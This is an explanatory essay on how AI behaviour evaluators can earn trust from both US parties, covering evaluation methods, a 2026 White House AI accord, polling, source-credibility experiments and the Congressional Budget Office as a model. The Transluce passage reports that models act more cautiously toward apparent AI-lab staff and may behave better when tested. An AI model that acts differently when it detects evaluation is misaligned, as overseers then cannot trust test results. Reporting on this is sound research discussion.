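# What makes an AI behaviour evaluator trusted across partisan divides

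## What is an AI behaviour evaluator, and why does party matter?

An AI behaviour evaluator is an organisation that tests what an AI system does and reports the results. It might test whether the system deceives its users, helps with attacks or favours a political side. AI companies, government offices, nonprofits and commercial audit firms all do this work. Few of the legislators, customers and voters who read the results could repeat the tests, so most have to decide whether to trust the evaluator.

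In American politics, this makes an evaluator a possible referee institution, meaning a body whose findings the public expects rival parties to accept even when those findings hurt them. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, has played that role since the 1970s, and fact-checkers and election officials play versions of it. Findings about AI can also hurt a party. Republicans can use a finding that chatbots lean left, and Democrats can use a finding that a lightly regulated industry is releasing dangerous models. The party hurt by a finding has a reason to ask who paid for the test.

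### From prompts to a verdict

In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published an evaluation that tested whether AI models behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the user's apparent identity. Any difference in the answers then had to come from the identity or from chance, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

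The evaluator then scores the answers. This needs a rule for what counts as a cautious or deceptive answer, which people or a second AI model apply. Transluce found that effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious, and the model's written reasoning was longer and more critical.

The published verdict comes last, and the evaluator has some freedom in wording it. "Models barely change with their audience" and "models take more care in front of their makers" would both fit those results. Somebody also chose the tasks and the scoring rule. A hostile reader can look for bias in any of these choices, and even an unbiased evaluator has to make them.

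Evaluators run three kinds of tests. Tests of dangerous abilities measure what a model could do for someone who wants to cause harm, such as break into a computer network or help make a biological weapon. Tests of misbehaviour check whether the model acts against its users' or makers' wishes, for example by lying, working around a restriction, or acting differently when it detects a test. Tests of political slant check whether its answers systematically favour one political side. Slant tests carry the most obvious partisan risk, because scoring them requires deciding what a neutral answer looks like. The result of a hacking test is less open to dispute, because evaluators can check whether the model got into the practice server.

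### Who does the testing

Developers, the companies that build AI models, test their own products before release. They know the systems best and have the most to lose from a bad result. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) names this conflict of interest as a key problem. It distinguishes four options for who writes a test: a government, a government working with contractors, an outside organisation funded by a grant, or the developer itself. It also notes that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting one sometimes blurs. This matters for independence because an outside body that runs a developer's own test relies on the developer's idea of what to look for.

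Governments have set up centres to test AI models. The American one, in the Commerce Department, was first called the AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, and since autumn 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has had considerable political troubles of its own. Hatheway (2026), in the opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that the centre works through voluntary agreements with developers, concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tests advanced models.

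Third-party evaluators are those that are neither developers nor part of government. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, is among the best known. According to Hatheway, OpenAI and Anthropic give METR access to models before release, the labs it works with give it computing credits, and critics fault it for these ties. Commercial auditors are newer to this work. They have long checked companies' security and privacy controls for a fee and now sell similar checks on AI. Congress may add another type. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House draft bill from June 2026, has a part on independent verification. This idea is behind proposals for government-licensed private checkers, called independent verification organizations.

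### The White House accord

Demand for outside evaluators rose sharply on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

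- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its makers intend), including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other people's systems;
- an internal team that checks those controls and sees that the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
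- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

None of this is law, though Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves room for later laws or regulations. The signatories' allies and critics already read it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the companies as having accepted responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". An earlier executive order (Newsday, 2026) lets the federal government vet advanced models for security risks for up to a month before release, but participation is also voluntary.

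The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026) lists the resulting deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

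It is also unclear what the auditors will audit. The September text concerns whether a company's controls work. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Checking that a company follows its own monitoring procedure is a different job from testing how its model behaves, and a firm could be good at one and bad at the other.

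Desai (2026) also points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a second auditor asks for rules on the profession, arguing that they would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both authors sell audits and would probably benefit from strict entry requirements. Their factual complaint is still credible, because Krywko also reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit.

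Six companies are choosing and paying their own auditors, on short notice and without agreed qualifications, under an accord signed by one party's president. The companies also have political associations. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", and Musk worked in Trump's administration in 2025. People on the right would probably be suspicious of a clean report on Anthropic, and people on the left of a clean report on Musk's company, whatever the auditors did.

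### Two numbers, and a third thing they leave out

A body has cross-partisan credibility when supporters of both parties treat its findings as evidence, including findings they dislike. Polls rarely measure this directly, but two numbers approximate it. The first is the level of trust, measured here as the average of the share of Democrats who trust the body (*D*) and the share of Republicans who do (*R*). The second is the trust gap, *D* − *R*, which is positive when Democrats trust the body more. Trust among supporters of the more sceptical party equals the level minus half the absolute value of the gap.

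Three imaginary evaluators show why both numbers are necessary.

| Imaginary evaluator | Democrats who trust it | Republicans who trust it | Level | Gap | More sceptical party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 20% | 21% | 2 points | 20% |
| B | 70% | 56% | 63% | 14 points | 56% |
| C | 82% | 30% | 56% | 52 points | 30% |

About four in five people in each party do not trust A, so its reports would not settle any disputes, even though it has by far the smallest partisan gap. B's gap is seven times as large, but a majority in each party trusts it. C could match A's gap by losing 50 points of trust among Democrats, without gaining any among Republicans. A narrower gap is an improvement only if trust has risen in the party where it was lower.

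Neither number measures trustworthiness, which is how accurate and impartial a body actually is. Desai gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls. The firm runs tests within an agreed narrow scope and issues a favourable report, and it may have helped design the controls it tested. Customers could easily mistake the limited findings for a general endorsement. If Democrats and Republicans made that mistake equally often, the trust gap would be zero.

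In the opposite case, one party distrusts a careful evaluator because it disliked the findings. The evaluator could raise its poll numbers by softening its reports. The main reason to distinguish trust from trustworthiness is that some ways of gaining trust, like this one, make an evaluator worse.

Honest evaluators can also be wrong. Transluce's result is a problem for all evaluators, including any with a bipartisan board, because a model that behaves better for people at AI labs may also behave better for people who test it. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

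### Whom do Americans want to test AI?

Opinion about AI in general has been dividing by party. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025 found that 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, up from 31% in 2021. Among Republicans, who had been the more worried party, the share had fallen by 9 points since 2023. Views of AI companies have moved further. The Washington Times (2026), citing the Axios Harris reputation poll, reported that the parties viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, but that by 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them and Republicans had come to view them more favourably.

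The parties are less divided over regulation than this might suggest. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said government had done too little to regulate AI. The Republican figure was 53% in the spring.

On testing, the parties come closer still. Three polls give figures for both.

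The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* asked about a compulsory government-run test for AI programs that make decisions with a significant impact on people's lives, and compared it to the testing of new drugs. According to the University of Maryland, the 2025 survey sampled 1,202 adults, who first read pro and con arguments reviewed by experts from each side. *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, from the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies, asked 1,000 Americans in May 2026 about the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports a 2026 AI Policy Institute poll that asked whether government should create a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release.

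| Poll | Tester in the question | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | "Government-run test" | 81% | 84% | −3 |
| Institute for Family Studies | The White House | 79% (Harris voters) | 90% (Trump voters) | −11 |
| Fort Worth Star-Telegram | Government review process | 76% | 64% | +12 |

Support is high in every cell, but the more supportive party differs between rows. With samples of 1,000 to 1,200, chance alone can produce a gap of about five points, so the first row shows no real difference between the parties. The other two rows probably show a real one. The wording may explain part of it, since Trump's voters were keener on a test that came from Trump's White House. The Institute for Family Studies also asked about testing for national security and for the well-being of children and families without mentioning the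 White House, and Trump and Harris voters were equally in favour. Those were different questions, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that people react to who owns a test as well as to the test itself.

The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports a poll of only Republican voters, in which 71% favoured mandatory testing, 17% favoured voluntary testing by companies and 12% favoured release without testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, sponsored the poll.

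These questions are mostly about whether testing should happen. Fewer polls let people choose who should do it, and those that do tend not to report results by party. In a 2025 Gallup survey (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*), 72% of adults said independent experts should test AI systems before release, against 48% for the government and 37% for each company. People could evidently pick more than one, since the figures total more than 100%. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, asked who should determine the development of advanced AI. Technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

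The best recent evidence is Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults. It found 89% in favour of requiring companies to have their most powerful systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". Support that high limits how large the gap between parties could be. If Democrats and Republicans each made up 40% of the sample, at least 72% of each party must have been in favour.

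Support for an unnamed independent evaluator is easy to get, though, since respondents can imagine one they like. Named bodies get much less support. In the same survey, 30% of respondents trusted the US government more than Anthropic to determine whether a particular Anthropic model was safe, and 14% trusted Anthropic more. The other 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

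## How do people decide whether a referee is neutral?

People who cannot assess a test themselves have to decide whether to trust whoever runs it. Most research on how they do this concerns news outlets, think tanks and scientists, but people face much the same problem with AI evaluators.

### The cues

A competent referee can still mislead. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) give the example of an insurance claims adjuster, who knows what damaged goods are worth but might estimate too low because the adjuster's company has to pay. They distinguish a source's expertise from its bias, and both from the point of view of the person judging it. A Democrat and a Republican may react differently to the same expert.

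*Consuming Information from Sources Perceived as Biased versus Untrustworthy* (Wallace, Wegener and Petty, 2020) explains that people also distinguish bias from dishonesty. Wallace gave Courthouse News the example of a grandmother who says her grandson is the best soccer player around. Most people think grandmothers are honest, but they don't believe her. Likewise, people could believe that an evaluator's staff are honest but still discount their findings because they think the staff favour a company or a party.

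People often doubt the motives of even highly qualified experts. *There is not one public* (2026) cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23% of American adults thought that concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. Better qualifications would do little to remove this doubt.

A third cue is who vouches for the source. *Endorsements vs. information* (2025) reports an October 2020 experiment in which President Trump's endorsement of the coming COVID-19 vaccine lowered people's intention to take it by 9 percentage points on average and widened the gap between the parties. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, a government medical expert, raised intention by 5.5 points, with no difference between the parties. Trump's endorsement did help among his own voters, at least later on. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions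 of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) showed some of their 387 unvaccinated participants a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine. Those who saw it were 85% more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" about getting vaccinated. Praise from a Republican White House could therefore raise Republicans' trust in an AI auditor and lower Democrats' trust, and praise from a Democratic one would probably do the reverse.

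The last cue is whether the verdict goes against the side people think the source is on. Chiang and Knight (2011) found that a newspaper's endorsement of a political candidate moved voters more when the paper's usual slant was against that candidate. A simple calculation shows why it would be reasonable for voters to respond this way.

### An illustration with numbers

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, an evaluator tests an AI model made by a company in the rival political camp. A reader thinks there is a probability *b* that the evaluator is biased and will fail the model whatever the tests show. An unbiased evaluator is right 90% of the time. Before the verdict, the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a serious fault.

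A faulty model then fails with probability *b* + 0.9(1 − *b*), and a sound one with probability *b* + 0.1(1 − *b*). With even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives the reader's belief in a fault after a "fail" as the first of these divided by their sum:

P(fault | fail) = [*b* + 0.9(1 − *b*)] / (1 + *b*)

A "pass" can only come from an unbiased evaluator. Its probability is 0.1(1 − *b*) for a faulty model and 0.9(1 − *b*) for a sound one, so the factor (1 − *b*) cancels:

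P(fault | pass) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1

| Reader's suspicion of bias (*b*) | Belief in a fault after a "fail" | Belief in a fault after a "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 10% |

A reader who suspects an evaluator of bias against a company learns little from a "fail", since a biased evaluator would have given one anyway, but a "pass" convinces that reader as much as it convinces someone who trusts the evaluator. Suspicion makes a "pass" seem less likely in advance but doesn't change what it means. People on the right who think an evaluator leans left should still believe it when it clears Musk's xAI, and people on the left who think an evaluator leans right should believe it when it clears Anthropic.

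Suspected incompetence weakens all of an evaluator's verdicts, whereas suspected bias weakens only those that fit the bias. If an unbiased evaluator is right only 60% of the time, its "fail" also raises the reader's belief to 60%, but its "pass" lowers that belief only to 40%.

The "pass" keeps its full force only because the biased evaluator in this model never passes a rival. If it passed rivals one time in five regardless of the tests, perhaps to look fair, a "pass" would leave the reader with *b* = 0.6 at 25% instead of 10%. Giving surprising verdicts to help its reputation would therefore be dishonest and would also make an evaluator's surprising verdicts less persuasive.

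Readers can also use the verdict to revise their opinion of the evaluator. Suppose two people both start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the evaluator is biased (*b* = 0.1). The first thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a fault, and the second thinks there is a 90% chance. After a "fail", the first person's suspicion of bias rises to 38%, and the second person's rises only to 12%. Both have reasoned correctly from their starting beliefs, but they now disagree about the evaluator as well as the model.

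### The hostile media effect

In that example, only the person who disliked the verdict became much more suspicious. In the hostile media effect, partisans on both sides see the same report as biased against their own side.

In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in refugee camps in Beirut. The students rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in favour of Israel), with 5 meaning impartial. The 68 pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9, and the 27 pro-Arab students gave it 6.7.

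Part of the disagreement was about standards. Someone who believes that nearly all the good evidence is on one side will find an evenly balanced report unfair. But the two groups also disagreed about what they had watched. Pro-Arab students reported that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable, while pro-Israeli students reported 16%. Each group expected the broadcasts to turn neutral viewers against its own side. The groups still disagreed about bias after the researchers controlled for what the students thought the programmes contained, so both explanations seem partly right.

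The students who rated themselves most knowledgeable saw the most bias against their side. They also tended to be the most emotionally involved, so it is hard to tell whether knowledge or emotion mattered more. Either way, an AI evaluator's harshest critics may well include people who follow the subject closely.

Vallone and colleagues suggested that sports referees and labour arbitrators would face the same accusations however impartial they were. Their experiment gives little support to referees who take complaints from both sides as a sign that they are being fair. If partisans on both sides complain about mildly slanted reports as well as balanced ones, their complaints are weak evidence that a report is balanced.

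The effect does not always appear. Before the Beirut study, the same researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, after the 1980 election, to rate articles about it. The participants showed no general tendency to see hostile bias, and few still had strong feelings about the election. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) describes the effect as robust across topics, media formats and countries, but it probably appears only when people care about the subject. Tests of political slant are therefore more likely to trigger it than hacking tests.

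Perceived bias also depends partly on the text itself. Feroz and Kunst recruited 179 Republicans to rate opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. A language model had replaced the emotive words in some of the headlines with milder ones, but this did not change the ratings. In a second experiment, the model changed how the headlines framed the issue. Conservatives then found them more trustworthy and more complete, and liberals did not react against them. An evaluator could probably reduce suspicion by changing how it frames a question, but using milder words alone is unlikely to help.

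### The value of a nonpartisan label

Jacobsen (2019), in *How Do Different Sources of Policy Analysis Affect Policy Preferences?*, tested how a research organisation's partisan label affects people's response to the same finding. In February 2017, 1,443 Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, chose between two policies in each of five areas, such as a carbon tax or a biofuel standard. A control group saw only descriptions of the policies. Everyone else also read that research had found one of the two more cost-effective. Jacobsen randomly described the organisation behind the research as liberal, conservative or nonpartisan.

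Without any research, people chose the policy 43% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each source added, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and education.

| Source of the research | Everyone | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal organisation | +6.3 | +8.9 | +8.1 | +2.2 |
| Nonpartisan organisation | +12.2 | +13.7 | +17.8 | +7.9 |
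| Conservative organisation | +4.2 | +0.2 | +5.5 | +8.9 |

In this experiment, liberals ignored the conservative organisation, and the small effect of the liberal organisation on conservatives could be due to chance. The nonpartisan organisation influenced all three groups. It influenced conservatives about as much as the conservative organisation did, and liberals at least as much as the liberal one did.

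The same survey ended with a more general question, which *Market-Based Policies, Public Opinion, and Information* (Jacobsen, 2020) analyses separately. The favoured policies all worked through financial incentives, and Jacobsen asked participants whether they generally preferred this market-based approach. Research from the nonpartisan organisation raised support by 11 points. Research from the partisan organisations, taken together, had no statistically significant effect. Because the participants were the same, this is a second outcome of one experiment, not a replication.

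Jacobsen's results also allow a rough check of whether surprising verdicts persuade more. Liberals in the sample liked the carbon tax more than conservatives did, while conservatives much preferred tax credits for private health insurance to government-provided insurance. If surprise persuades, the liberal organisation's support for tax credits should have impressed conservatives more than its support for a carbon tax. The estimates of +7 and −4 points respectively fit that prediction, but each has a margin of error of more than 11 points. Liberals showed no matching pattern in their response to the conservative organisation. The experiment was too small to settle the question.

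A greater difficulty is that Jacobsen invented the findings and gave the organisations no names. The survey simply told people that the nonpartisan organisation was politically neutral. A real evaluator can also call itself neutral, but its opponents can dispute this.

### Warnings of bias

An experiment with ChatGPT shows what such opponents might achieve. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

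Beforehand, the researchers randomly gave each person one of four introductions:

- no information at all;
- a general warning that AI systems may still be biased, without naming a direction;
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party;
- the same warning, with facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of Altman with a politician from the other party.

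With no information, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The warning about training data alone reduced persuasion by 23%. With no information, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning. Democrats and Republicans reacted to a similar degree.

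The general warning had almost no effect. An evaluator can probably admit that its methods are imperfect without losing much trust, but a claim that it favours the other party does real damage. People who had read the strongest warning wrote and argued more.

Republicans read that Altman had given $200,000 to help re-elect Biden, and Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund. Everything they read about him was true, but the selection made his company look like an opponent to both parties. Someone could do the same to most evaluators that have a few donors and a staff with political histories.

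Still, most of the persuasive effect remained. ChatGPT was arguing a case in these conversations rather than delivering a verdict, so the percentages may not carry over to evaluators. A warning might hurt an evaluator more, because readers of a technical test report often can't weigh the arguments for themselves as these participants could.

### When the referee takes a side

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, measured how learning of this affected people's trust in the journal. In the summer of 2021, half of a sample of 4,260 Americans read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

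Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered ratings of how well informed *Nature* was by 0.85 standard deviations and ratings of its impartiality by 0.63. These are large effects for a short message. Biden supporters' ratings rose by only about 0.11 and 0.05, and the second increase could be due to chance. Zhang found little evidence that the message changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

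The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. In the control group, 37% of Trump supporters asked for the *Nature* article. Among those who had read about the endorsement, the share was about 14 percentage points lower.

Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. This suggests that they were updating their beliefs about the journal, roughly as the reader in the illustration does, since a passing irritation should have affected both groups alike. In the illustration, bias and accuracy are separate quantities, but Trump supporters marked *Nature* down even more for competence than for impartiality. People may also start to doubt the technical skill of an evaluator that seems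 partisan.

Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise*", reanalysed Zhang's data and confirmed the main result. They found weaker evidence for Zhang's further claim that *Nature*'s endorsement reduced trust in scientists generally.

Supporting a policy may damage credibility less than supporting a candidate. Zhang cites a 2017 experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists lost little or no credibility by advocating climate policies. This might be somewhat reassuring for AI evaluators who comment on bills, though supporting a bill that only one party backs could be closer to endorsing a candidate.

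### When cues stop working

Sometimes the source of a message makes no difference. In *The Effects of Source Cues and Issue Frames During COVID-19*, Case, Eddy and colleagues (2021) gave 4,686 Americans short messages about the pandemic in May 2020. The speaker was either an expert or an ordinary person, such as an election official or a voter for messages about postal ballots. Expertise had no detectable effect on people's views, which depended much more on ideology, age and the news they followed. Case and colleagues think this was most likely because politicians and media outlets had already taken sides on a widely followed subject.

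AI evaluators are not yet in that position. In the ChatGPT experiment, most people who had not read a warning had no strong opinion about which way the system leaned. Evaluators' reputations are probably still easy to improve or damage.

How long any change would last is unknown. These experiments mostly survey people once, within minutes of their reading something. Testing a single message might overstate the damage if people soon forget it, or understate the damage if a party's politicians repeat the accusation for years. A working referee also keeps issuing verdicts, some of which will go against the side it supposedly favours. *Nature* is unusual among the sources because it is a real referee with a long record, and none of the experiments tested an AI evaluator.

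## Why do both parties still use the Congressional Budget Office?

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes about a thousand estimates a year of how bills would affect federal spending, revenue and the deficit. Politicians in both parties have attacked its numbers, sometimes within days of quoting them with approval.

### Why Congress wanted its own numbers

Until 1974, Congress depended on the executive branch to tell it what bills would cost. When President Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated, it responded with a budget act that, among other things, created CBO. Alice Rivlin, the office's first director, recalled this history in an article for Brookings, a think tank. The new office gave legislators an alternative to the president's budget staff, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

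The original conflict was therefore between Congress and the president, not between Democrats and Republicans. Philip Joyce, a public policy professor who wrote a history of the office, sees this as a reason for both parties to protect it. He points out that Republican and Democratic Congresses have both used CBO to resist presidents (Joyce, 2017). A party that controls both Congress and the White House may find the office a nuisance, but will probably face a president from the other party before long.

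### One estimate, from bill to publication

President Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", shows how the process works. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) describes the usual steps.

CBO often starts work before a bill is public. Committee staff can send it a draft, get a confidential preliminary estimate and revise the draft in response. Once the text is public, CBO gives its preliminary figures to anyone who asks. In May 2025, according to Washington Monthly (2025), Democrats on a House committee circulated a partial CBO analysis of the Republican majority's health and energy proposals. CBO estimated that the proposals would cut spending by $912 billion over ten years and that 8.6 million people would lose health insurance.

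The law requires CBO to produce a formal cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. CBO's analysts start from a baseline, a ten-year projection of the budget under current law, and estimate how the bill as written would change it. They allow for changes in behaviour, such as more people claiming a benefit, and aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. For most tax provisions, the law requires CBO to use figures from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, another nonpartisan body in Congress.

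The New Republic reports that the CBO estimated the House version of the 2025 bill would reduce revenue by $3.7 trillion and spending by $1.3 trillion over ten years. The resulting $2.4 trillion increase in deficits caused the dispute.

After internal review, CBO sends an estimate to the bill's sponsor, the senior members from both parties on the relevant committees, and the House and Senate Budget Committees. It posts the estimate on its website soon afterwards. The estimate is only advisory, and the Budget Committees decide whether to use it in enforcing Congress's budget rules. But members can object to a bill that breaks those rules, so its supporters have a reason to care about the estimate even if they think it is wrong.

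The Senate then changed the bill. The New Republic reported that CBO estimated the final law would reduce revenue by $4.5 trillion and spending by $1.1 trillion, adding $3.4 trillion to deficits. The two estimates were for different texts, so the $1 trillion difference between them does not measure CBO's error.

### The safeguards

The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint CBO's director to a renewable four-year term, after hearing from the two Budget Committees. The law requires them to ignore party, but *‘Truth is our only refuge’*, an article in The Conversation by a former CBO employee, says that in practice the majority parties on the House and Senate committees take turns choosing. Joint appointment forces the parties to compromise only when each controls one chamber, as they did in 2019. That year they chose the current director, Phillip Swagel,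 an economist who had worked for President George W. Bush.

The director hires the other staff, about 270 people, for their professional competence and without regard to party. CBO does not try to balance Democrats and Republicans. For most jobs, it also considers whether outsiders would see a candidate as free from political bias. Its rules restrict financial conflicts of interest and political activity. Under the policy on political activity, quoted by Fox News, the specific positions an employee takes are "irrelevant" because any association with political activity could harm the office's reputation.

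Outside experts with a range of views review CBO's reports. The office also checks whether the people on its advisory panels are very active in politics or have money at stake.

A less obvious protection is that all the office's estimates have to be consistent with the same economic and budget projections. An analyst who wanted to help one party's tax cut by assuming faster growth would have to change a forecast that the other party's bills also rely on. Analysts still have room for judgement about individual programmes, such as how many people will enrol in a new insurance scheme, and *The Conversation* says these judgements can lead to allegations of partisanship.

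CBO also makes no policy recommendations. Rivlin insisted on this from the start and, in testimony published by Brookings, called it her most important contribution to the office's nonpartisan credibility. If legislators want ideas for reducing the deficit, CBO gives them a list of options with arguments for and against each. CBO reasons that policy choices depend on value judgements, which Congress should make. An estimate can still lead to a bill's defeat, but the rule protects CBO from the kind of damage that *Nature* did to itself by endorsing a candidate. An AI evaluator could follow the same rule by reporting how often a model deceives people without saying whether the government should restrict the model.

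The office's mandate is narrow for similar reasons. Some people want its estimates to cover more than federal costs. In *Testimony of Philip G. Joyce* (2021), Joyce told a House committee that broader analyses do not generally fit CBO's role and could require much more money.

Finally, everyone gets the same published results. If the legislator who requested a report withdraws the request when the work is nearly complete, CBO publishes the report anyway, so nobody can easily suppress an unwelcome finding. The confidential early estimates are an exception, which CBO accepts because committees might stop asking for them if they had to test their ideas in public.

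### How accurate are the forecasts?

Each year CBO compares its budget projections with what happened. It first adjusts the projections for laws that Congress passed after they were made, since it does not try to predict legislation. The table combines CBO's report on fiscal year 2023 with its reports on 2024 (CBO, 2025) and 2025 (CBO, 2026). Each row uses a projection made in the spring or early summer before the fiscal year began.

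| Fiscal year | Projected revenue | Projected spending | Projected deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% too high | 9% too low | too low by 3.9% of GDP |
| 2024 | 1% too low | 6% too low | too low by 1.1% of GDP |
| 2025 | 6% too low | 2% too low | too high by 0.7% of GDP |
| Average error since the 1980s, ignoring direction | 6% | 3% | 1.1% of GDP |

CBO called its 2023 error of about a trillion dollars unusually large. Its 2025 revenue error was normal in size, and more than a third of it came from tariffs. CBO had projected $76 billion in customs duties, assuming tariffs would stay as they were. The Trump administration raised them, and the government collected $195 billion.

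RealClearMarkets (2026) used the newest of these reports to argue that CBO's forecasts are "almost always wrong", but so is nearly any forecast that gives a single number. The size and direction of the errors are more informative. In its critical 2026 report, *Scoring the Score Keepers*, OpenTheBooks accepts that CBO's routine forecasts are generally reliable, that CBO's revenue projections have been too high about as often as too low, and that its error rates are similar to OMB's. It criticises CBO's estimates for major bills, including the 2009 stimulus, the Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") and the Inflation Reduction Act.

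Republicans most often cite the tax cuts of 2017. In April 2018 CBO projected $27 trillion in revenue over the next seven fiscal years, and the government collected about $1.5 trillion more. *What is the CBO* (Freking, 2025) gives Swagel's explanation that high inflation after the pandemic added about $900 billion, stronger economic activity in the later years added $700 billion and new tariffs added $250 billion, while other laws offset part of the total.

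Joyce has written that the gap was entirely due to inflation, but by Swagel's figures inflation accounted for only about half of the upward pressure. Republicans could reasonably argue that the tax cuts caused some of the $700 billion, which is hard to settle because nobody can observe what the economy would have done without them. The whole gap was less than 6% of the projected total, about the same as CBO's average error for a single year.

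Another wrong forecast is harder to excuse. As the conservative site RedState notes, CBO predicted in 2017 that repealing the penalty for going without health insurance would cause 13 million people to lose coverage, but nothing like that happened.

Budget projections could be right on average even if the estimates for individual bills were biased. A fair test would compare the errors in the estimates for a full set of Democratic and Republican bills. A list of famous mistakes isn't a fair test, because whoever compiles it chooses which mistakes to include.

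The best available substitute is expert opinion. Kent Clark Center's *The CBO* reports a poll that asked prominent academic economists whether CBO had historically issued credible forecasts for both parties' proposals, after adjusting for the legal limits on what the office can assume. Of the 39 who answered, 35 agreed, two were uncertain, two had no opinion and none disagreed. David Autor of MIT commented that CBO errs, "but not systematically or with partisan intent". Steven Kaplan of Chicago was uncertain because he found it hard to adjust for the legal limits. The lack of any dissent is some evidence of CBO's credibility, though a sceptical Republican might not accept academic economists as judges.

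### Attacks from both parties

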